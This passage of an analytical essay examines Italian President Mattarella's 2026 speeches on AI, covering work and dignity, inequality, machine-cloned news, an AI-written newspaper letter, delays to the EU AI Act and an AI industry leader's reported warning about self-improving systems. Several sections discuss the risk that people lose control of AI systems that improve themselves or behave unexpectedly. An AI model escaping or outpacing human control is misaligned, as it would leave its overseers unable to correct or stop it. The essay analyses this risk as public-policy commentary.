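There he said that work lets people put down roots and makes them responsible for the society they leave to their children. He called it an expression of freedom, a form of dignity and an instrument of participation. He also recalled Meuccio Ruini, who chaired the commission that drafted the Constitution after the war and thought Italy was entering a new phase because it was joining "purely political" democracy to a social and economic one. On this view, Article 1, which founds the Republic on work, gives citizens a part in running the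 country that voting every few years does not. If they lose that part, a payment does not replace it.

In Venice he supported his argument by quoting Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching), *Magnifica humanitas*, which had appeared shortly before. Leo writes there that work is "not merely a means of livelihood" but also a place for expression, relationships and contributing to the community. Mattarella concluded from the encyclical that AI must respect each person's abilities and not reduce the person to a marginal part of an automated process. He had used human dignity as his test for AI since 2023, and the encyclical helped him apply it within workplaces, where a firm could fail the test without cutting any staff.

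In Venice, King Felipe VI cited the same encyclical's requirement that automation serve human dignity and the common good. But according to The Diplomat in Spain, he also said that Europe must not be late, because it would then depend on other people's decisions. This pressure makes the test of dignity difficult to apply in practice. A firm that redesigns its work slowly and carefully may lose customers to one that does not, and then its employees lose their jobs anyway.

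Another objection is that many people find little self-expression in their jobs and would gladly work less, while carers and pensioners contribute a great deal without being employed. If citizenship depends too closely on having a job, carers and pensioners become lesser citizens, which Mattarella surely does not intend. His argument is most convincing as a warning against treating displaced workers as an expense. It is less useful for deciding which jobs are worth keeping when a machine can do them.

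### Does AI widen the gaps?

In February 2026, Lagarde told the European Parliament that AI was raising productivity without causing widespread job losses so far, as Cygnus (2026) reported in *ECB's Lagarde says AI is boosting productivity*. Her colleague Philip Lane found in *AI and the euro area economy* that firms and workers were adopting AI rapidly and that digital investment was rising. Employment in the euro area had therefore held up while many firms were already using AI, which is somewhat more reassuring than if hardly any had tried it. This fits Mattarella's claim in Pontedera that AI transforms work and does not eliminate it, though it is weak evidence about the effects of later, more capable systems.

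It does not settle his claim about inequality, because gaps can widen without anybody losing a job. Profits may grow faster than wages, or the pay gap between people who use AI well and everyone else may grow. Lagarde expected the second in a speech in April 2025 (ECB, 2025). She cited research estimating that 23 to 29 per cent of workers in Europe are in jobs highly exposed to AI, meaning that AI could do or change much of the job, not that the job will disappear. But even if AI helps more workers than it replaces, she said, "we are likely to see an increase in labor-market inequality", because employers will want skilled people who can use it and those less able to learn new skills could suffer (quoted in American Banker, *Lagarde sees danger that AI could breed inequality in Europe*).

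A central banker with a large research staff shares Mattarella's expectation, but it is still a prediction. There is a respectable argument for the opposite result among workers. If a beginner with a chatbot can do what only an expert could before, the gap between them shrinks, and perhaps the gap in their pay does too. Mattarella's case is stronger for owners than for workers, because the capital, energy and data behind the largest models are very expensive, and cheap access to a chatbot gives the user no share in them.

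### The 99 per cent

Mattarella also told the symposium, without giving a source, that 99 per cent of the world's population are "mere passive users" of new technologies. He said that only a few people can understand how these technologies work or take part in programming them, and that this trend must be reversed urgently. Six weeks later Alfonso Raimo, president of the parliamentary press association, repeated the figure to him in a speech, FNSI's *Saluto al Ventaglio del Quirinale Sergio Mattarella* (2026), also without a source.

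Read literally, the claim is wrong about AI, at least in Italy. *Cittadini e ICT* (2026), a survey by Istat, the national statistics office, found that 17.8 per cent of people aged 14 and over had used AI tools in the previous three months. More than four in five had not, or did not know that they had. They were non-users more than passive users, and for them the first gap is between using AI and not using it. Mattarella was speaking of new technologies in general, including phones and the internet, but a good part of humanity still lacks a usable internet connection too.

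Perhaps he meant only that very few people can build these systems. One per cent of the world's population is a little over 80 million, which is not an absurd guess at how many people can program. It is far too high for the number who can change a leading AI model, since only a few companies make those. The figure is best read as "almost everyone".

"Passive" is the more doubtful word. A nurse who uses AI to check a dose and notices a wrong answer is not passive, though she could not program the system. AI also lets people with no training produce simple software by describing what they want. A democracy needs enough independent people who can inspect the systems, and a public that can act on what they find. It does not need most citizens to be engineers, just as it does not need them to be able to design a power station. Mattarella's remark that citizens' awareness brings them freedom fits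 this view, and raising that awareness would be a better target than reducing the 99 per cent.

### Rules that have to work

Mattarella said that great innovations have always brought both hopes and fears, and that the right response is to govern AI without demonising it, so that people get its "immense positive effects". He said the strategies had been discussed enough and the European Union "must move from stating principles to taking concrete decisions". He called rules necessary but said it was now time to move from producing them to making things work. He also said member governments had to give up their "timidity and reservations" and stop holding back common action.

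Mattarella did not say which decisions he wanted, so both supporters and opponents of that year's delay to the AI Act's high-risk duties could have quoted him. The delay held up the rules on AI systems that rank job applicants, which were among the rules closest to the symposium's subject. Supporters could argue that companies needed time to make the rules workable, and opponents that Europe was once again stopping at principles.

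Mattarella said that no country can deal with AI alone. The same morning, Lagarde made a more definite proposal, calling for global governance modelled on the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons (The Next Web, 2026). Mattarella had himself placed AI alongside nuclear proliferation in December 2023, but in Venice he called only for a European response. In July, speaking about Europe generally, he described a way to proceed without reluctant governments. He recalled that the euro and the Schengen area of free movement each began with some of the member states, and that others joined later.

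### News and its witnesses

Mattarella also worries about the power of a few owners over the news. In late January he wrote an article for the thirtieth anniversary of the newspaper Il Foglio, which Blitz Quotidiano quotes at length. He listed AI among the challenges to liberal democracies, along with rapid technological change, fake news and the concentration of new media "in a few hands". He wrote that there was a particularly high risk of a uniform global communication "steered by interests" replacing pluralism, the presence of many independent voices. His concern about media ownership goes back to his resignation as a minister in 1990.

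In the article he called newspapers a "counter-power" that encourages critical thought and free choice. In December 2023 he had used the same term to criticise oligarchs who behave like rivals to the state. Evidently he accepts private power that stands up to governments, but he wants there to be many such powers so that readers can compare them. That is harder when a few companies decide what most people see. AI could add to the problem if many readers get their news as a summary from one of a handful of systems, though he did not say this explicitly.

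Mattarella returned to AI in journalism on 30 July at the Ventaglio, the yearly meeting before the summer break at which parliamentary reporters give the President a decorated fan. Raimo had spoken of organised disinformation campaigns that use AI and social media. Il Foglio's *Mattarella challenges the fake pacifists* (2026), which prints the whole speech in English, shows that Mattarella addressed a more ordinary danger: "news clones", machine-generated articles that reproduce endlessly across the web without verification, while automatic translation multiplies them further. He asked, "What facts do they bear witness to?", and whether there could be news without journalists. Information, he said, is not "a caricature of Dolly the sheep", the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. He added that errors in AI tools' answers were beginning to accumulate, but he gave no examples.

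In 2023 he had feared fabricated videos made to deceive. A news clone may be made without any intent to deceive, and every sentence in it may be true, but he objects that nobody takes responsibility for it. Earlier in the speech he had called journalists witnesses to events. A witness was there, or asked those who were, and can be questioned afterwards. Many copies of one report may look like independent confirmation when only one person, or nobody, checked it.

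This definition of news is a little narrow, because reporters often write from court judgments, statistics and agency copy without witnessing anything. The standard he had set in Venice, that people must account for what they do, fits journalism better because it also covers reporters who did not witness what they describe. He also asked for action on the EU's media freedom rules, which deal with editorial independence and with media content on large platforms. The rules had applied since August 2025, and he found it hard to understand why governments, including Italy's, were so late in fully implementing them.

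### The answer from Il Foglio's AI

Il Foglio replied the next day with an open letter, *Notes to Mattarella on the relationship between journalism and AI* (2026), which it presented as the work of its own AI. The letter grants his main point, that there can be no news without journalists, but argues that journalism can be better with AI. The tool can find a document, compare statements or reconstruct a timeline, leaving reporters free to visit places and cultivate sources. The letter also argues that cloned news is older than AI, since newsrooms were already copying and pasting and passing off press releases as articles. It puts the emphasis on who commissioned a text, from which sources and under whose responsibility. It concludes that AI tests a journalist's method but does not replace the journalist.

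Much of this is right, and Mattarella had said nothing against using AI to search an archive. The AI Act makes a similar distinction, requiring publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. But the letter gives too little weight to how much AI reduces the work involved. Someone rewriting press releases by hand can produce perhaps a few dozen a day, whereas a program can produce thousands, and no newspaper can check them all.

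The letter's comparisons also make AI look better than they should. The letter likens AI to an MRI scanner, which no one accuses of wanting to be a doctor. But a scanner takes a new measurement of the patient, while a language model that rewrites the news adds no observation of its own. The letter also says that no one should judge a printing house by the false leaflets it might print, but a printing house, unlike a language model, does not compose the text it prints.

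AI could free reporters for better work, depending on how publishers use the time it saves. Raimo had told Mattarella the day before that publishers often pay journalists without a staff contract a few euros an article. Publishers who pay so little may well commission even less reporting once AI saves them time.

The letter also falls short of its own standard that the byline and the responsibility remain human, because it is signed "Foglio Ai", with no person's name. The newspaper is answerable for what it prints, but readers cannot tell who gave the instructions or how much an editor changed.

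Il Foglio's English text of the Ventaglio speech, which the paper labels as an AI translation, contains an error of the kind Mattarella was complaining about. He had condemned political violence and said that those who practise, preach or justify it attack the Constitution. In Il Foglio's version, those who practise the Constitution attack it. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tailoring laws to individual behaviour amounts to the state abdicating its responsibilities*, also an AI translation, gets the sentence right. An editor who compared Il Foglio's version with the Italian would have caught the error at once, though a single error is not evidence of how often such tools fail.

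## September to November 2026: the authority of states and the loss of control

By mid-September 2026, some of the people building AI were publicly asking to slow it down. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had resigned and accused the company of playing down the risk that AI poses to humanity's survival. A few days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in a long post. According to Sky TG24's *AI, Mattarella* (2026), he wrote that AI had become able to improve itself and that this, if left unchecked, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who run competing companies, supported him.

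Mattarella wrote to Pope Leo XIV on 14 September, the Pope's 71st birthday. Sky TG24 presented the letter as part of this debate, but the passage it quotes does not mention AI by name, and nothing shows that Amodei's post prompted it. Mattarella wrote that new technologies open up unprecedented possibilities but may also put at risk "the centrality of the human being" by widening existing social and economic gaps. His fear in the letter was about inequality, as in Venice in June, rather than human survival, which was Coxon's fear. He gave at least as much space to war, contempt for rules and climate change.

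### "Their lost authority"

The next day he received a delegation from the World Jurist Association and the World Law Foundation, two organisations that promote the rule of law. He told them that innovation must stay anchored to dignity, freedom and fundamental rights. He said this was a task for states and international bodies, which needed to restore "their lost authority" over private actors that he described as having boundless financial and technological power and being outside every rule. He hoped that states would hand the future to the young and not to "machinery that could take it away from them", as Radiocor's *AI* quotes him.

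The word "lost" implies that states once had this authority. They did have it over large companies in general, and in December 2023 Mattarella recalled how democracy ended governments' dependence on such companies. But the AI industry is so new that most governments never had much authority over it, so they have to build authority more than restore it.

Mattarella's phrase "outside every rule" is an exaggeration, and he contradicted it six weeks later when he praised the EU's rules on AI. He put the complaint better in Venice, where he said these companies claim to disregard the rules. This implies that rules exist and that the problem is enforcing them.

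At the same meeting he also set a limit on the authority he wants states to regain. il Giornale's *Il monito di Mattarella sull’AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that the inviolable rights of the person cannot be subordinate to "the contingencies of political decision". In his 2023 end-of-year message he had said only that the Constitution "recognises" rights, leaving his listeners to infer this limit. A government that wanted to use AI to watch its citizens could not honestly cite his call for stronger states in its defence.

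The remark about machinery is harder to interpret. In most of Mattarella's earlier speeches, a company or a government does harm with the technology, but here the machines themselves take something from people. He may only have meant that automation could leave the young without prospects. Read literally, though, the sentence comes close to describing loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct or stop the AI systems they have built.

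### The speech in Florence

On 26 October he raised that risk directly when he opened the festival of Italy's regions in Florence's Palazzo Vecchio. He had spoken at the same festival in Bari two years earlier. This time he spoke for half an hour, according to Zazoom's *Mattarella* (2026). The festival's theme was change, which he said science and technology were making ever faster.

Mattarella began, as he usually does, with the benefits. He said that AI already adds to collective well-being and could add much more, so it would be a mistake to stir up fear or reject it. But he also said people worried that it could become a means for a few to dominate the many, and he asked for swift and effective action against improper and uncontrolled uses. TG Toscana's *IA, Mattarella* (2026) reports his warning that simply watching computing power expand in every direction would endanger democracy and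 the values that protect human life. This is graver than his usual language, though it is not a prediction that AI will kill people.

He then turned to a risk that, in his words, Big Tech itself sometimes recognises. Developing models through machine learning, he said, could lead to "a loss of control of technological processes" (the Italian wording is in Sanremonews). In machine learning, developers train a system on data or reward it for good results, and it arrives at its own way of producing them instead of following rules the developers wrote. They can test how it behaves, but they cannot tell from the code what it will do in a situation they have not tried. As systems become more capable and act with less supervision, unexpected behaviour does more harm and people have less time to correct it.

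Mattarella's claim is broader than Amodei's warning about AI that improves itself, because it covers machine learning, which nearly all modern AI depends on. That includes email spam filters, which nobody expects to lose control of. Mattarella would have been more exact if he had said which models worried him. He presumably meant those of the largest companies, since the rest of the sentence is about them.

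He then said that competition among a few actors needed curbing because science cannot yet foresee its effects. Italpress's headline, *IA, Mattarella “Frenare competizione esasperata tra pochi soggetti”* (2026), uses *frenare*, to brake or curb. TG Toscana, which took its report from the agency, quoted him as saying *arrestare*, to stop, and changed several of his other words. Readers of that version could easily conclude that he had called for a halt. It is unknown whether a person or a program reworded the report, but it resembles the unchecked "news clones" he had complained about in July.

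In Florence he also returned to manipulated information. In 2023 he had mostly described what fabricated scenes might do to citizens' judgement. Now he said it was "already evident" that false news online can influence public opinion and people's choices, and not only in what they buy (Zazoom's *Mattarella a Firenze* (2026)). He offered no figures, and it is much harder to measure how many votes are changed than to show that somebody is trying to steer voters.

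TG Toscana's *Mattarella a Firenze per il Festival delle Regioni* (2026) reports that Mattarella asked the regions to make recent innovations last and to ensure that these improved public services, especially in regions that had fallen behind. He was speaking largely about reforms and investments under the post-pandemic recovery plan, including those in health care.

### Why loss of control is a different worry

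Until the autumn of 2026, Mattarella was mainly concerned with who held AI. A company that uses AI to manipulate voters and the Orwellian state he described in 2023 both still control their systems, and the remedy in both cases is to put the technology under rules made by elected institutions. If nobody controls the system, it matters much less whether its owner is honest, European or elected. A democratic government that rushed to train a powerful model could lose control of it just as a private company could.

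Competition connects the two worries. A company that spends six more months testing a model risks losing customers and investors to one that does not, so each may refuse to slow down first even if it would prefer that everyone did. Musk and Altman's support for Amodei's call was encouraging but not enough, because it did not bind any of them. A public rule would bind them all, which makes this a stronger argument for state authority than most of those Mattarella had used before.

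He was also right that the companies sometimes admit the risk, as Amodei did in his post. An admission against one's own interest usually deserves some weight. Sceptics reply that these admissions may serve the companies' interests, because a warning about a product's power also advertises it, and a slowdown could protect the companies already ahead. But Coxon gave up his job over the risk, and the companies' possible motives are a reason to check what they say, not to assume the risk is imaginary.

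Mattarella's worry about competition is in tension with his support for controlling monopolies. On 21 October, five days before he raised that worry in Florence, he told a ceremony for newly appointed Cavalieri del Lavoro that the old problem of monopolies was returning in satellites and AI. He cited Luigi Einaudi, the economist and later President, who had told the assembly that wrote the Constitution that monopolies cause unemployment and inequality. "The control of monopolies is freedom," Mattarella concluded, and he said national and EU rules serve this purpose (Radiocor's *Mattarella*). But the usual remedy for monopoly is more competition, and in Florence he thought there was already too much. Splitting one large AI company into three, for example, would weaken its owners but might add two competitors to the race.

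The two aims are compatible if governments limit competition only where it compromises safety. Governments let airlines compete on fares but not by skipping maintenance. AI companies could likewise compete on price and service while a public authority decides what tests a more powerful model must pass before release. The companies would struggle to arrange this privately because EU competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit technical development, with some exceptions.

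His other difficulty is Europe's own ambition. In December 2025 he said that EU countries had the resources to create their own AI model. This would make Europe less dependent on foreign companies, but it would also add a competitor to a race he now wants to curb. He has not said which aim should come first. A public European project could perhaps go more slowly because it would not need to please investors, though governments also feel pressure to keep up with their rivals.

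### No treaty, body or pause

The accounts of Mattarella's speech in Florence contain no proposal for curbing the race, such as a treaty, an international inspectorate or a pause in development. Curbing competition is also different from slowing development, because a project with no rivals could still move recklessly fast, and many rivals could move slowly under a common limit.

Mattarella has consistently called for international governance of AI but has been vague about the means. In January 2024, as Italy took over the G7 presidency, he asked for "global governance mechanisms". In September 2026 he spoke of the responsibility of international bodies. On 3 December, receiving a group of Nobel laureates, he asked for "common rules" and a shared commitment by the international community, so that AI would serve cooperation between peoples. Radiocor's *Mattarella* reports that he also called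 the use of AI in armed conflict especially delicate and described AI as a new field of competition between states that feeds inequality and imbalance.

This last point makes his programme harder to carry out. In September states had to recover authority over companies, but by December they were also competitors. A government that sees AI as a source of military or economic advantage has a motive to let its companies hurry, so giving it more authority over them will not necessarily slow them down. Sky TG24's *Mattarella* (2026) reports that on 26 November he shared the Pope's alarm about a return of the will to dominate and of barbarism in international relations. If such states agreed on common rules, each would need a way to check that the others were keeping them, and Mattarella has not discussed one.

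The Government is responsible for negotiating treaties, but a President can still say that the world needs one, as Pope Francis did in 2023.

### How good are Europe's rules?

Mattarella named one working example of public rules, those of the EU. He said in Florence that they were already among the most advanced AI rules in the world, able to steer development and, where necessary, limit uses that go against the general interest and fundamental rights. He added that people would do well to acknowledge this, which sounds like a reply to those who blame the EU for Europe's lag in technology.

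This is a fair description of what the EU has enacted, but it is only partly true of the protections people have now. An amendment to the AI Act, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, three months before he spoke, and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for uses such as ranking job applicants had been due in August 2026 and will now begin on 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, they will begin on 2 August 2028. On the day of the speech, employers that used AI to reject job applicants, and the makers of that software, had another thirteen months before these duties applied to them.

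The delay is defensible because the detailed technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready, and a duty that nobody knows how to fulfil does not protect people very well. The same amendment also bans AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, from 2 December 2026, so the EU can still limit a harmful use quickly when enough governments agree. But sixteen months is a long time in AI, and the delay hardly fits Mattarella's demand for swift action.

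In TG Toscana's account of his remarks on the EU, Mattarella does not mention the postponement. His office did not require him to keep quiet, since in July he had openly criticised governments for delays with the EU's media freedom rules. He did say that suitable regulation has to be put into effect as well as drawn up, which a listener who knew about the Omnibus could have taken as a mild rebuke.

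The delay matters less for loss of control, because the Omnibus did not postpone the AI Act's testing duties for the most powerful general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. The EU's voluntary code of practice for the developers of such models lists loss of control among the dangers they should assess. The weakness here, which predates the delay, is that the Act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market. A company could lose control of a model in its own laboratory, quite possibly outside Europe, before selling it to anyone.

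### The retreat of human intelligence

Mattarella spoke about AI again on 26 November, in a short greeting at the opening of the academic year at the Pontifical Lateran University in Rome. He called AI's prospects attractive in many ways but saw a risk of "a sort of retreat", in which people faced with new tools might stop applying and developing their own intelligence. Governing these tools, he said, demands "greater capacity, preparation and intellectual strength" (Radiocor's *Mattarella*). He credited the warning to Pope Leo, and ANSA linked it to the encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*.

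The Italian verb he used, *ritrarsi*, can mean either shrinking back from the tools or giving up one's own effort. Radiocor's headline suggests the first meaning, which would repeat his advice in Florence not to reject AI. The transcription in Zazoom's *Mattarella* (2026) includes a few extra words that describe intelligence itself as drawing back, so he was probably thinking mainly of people who let the machine think for them. He had told schoolchildren in Naples much the same about homework, and at the Lateran he applied the point to everyone who has to govern AI.

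People can also lose control of AI without a machine escaping or resisting anyone. An official who relies on AI to assess applications for a benefit may check its answers carefully in the first year. By the fifth year she may have forgotten how to assess an application herself, and her younger colleagues may never have learned. The law still requires a person to decide, and a person still signs, but nobody in the office could tell if the program was wrong.

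AI systems make mistakes that look plausible, and people often hand over to them the very skill needed to catch those mistakes. People have given up other skills to machines without much harm. Few adults can do long division quickly, for example, but this has not weakened democratic control, because calculators are reliable and users can usually spot an absurd result with a rough estimate. Not everyone has to keep every skill, but the doctors, judges and officials whom the law makes responsible for a decision need to keep theirs by regularly doing some of the work without the machine, even when using it would be faster.
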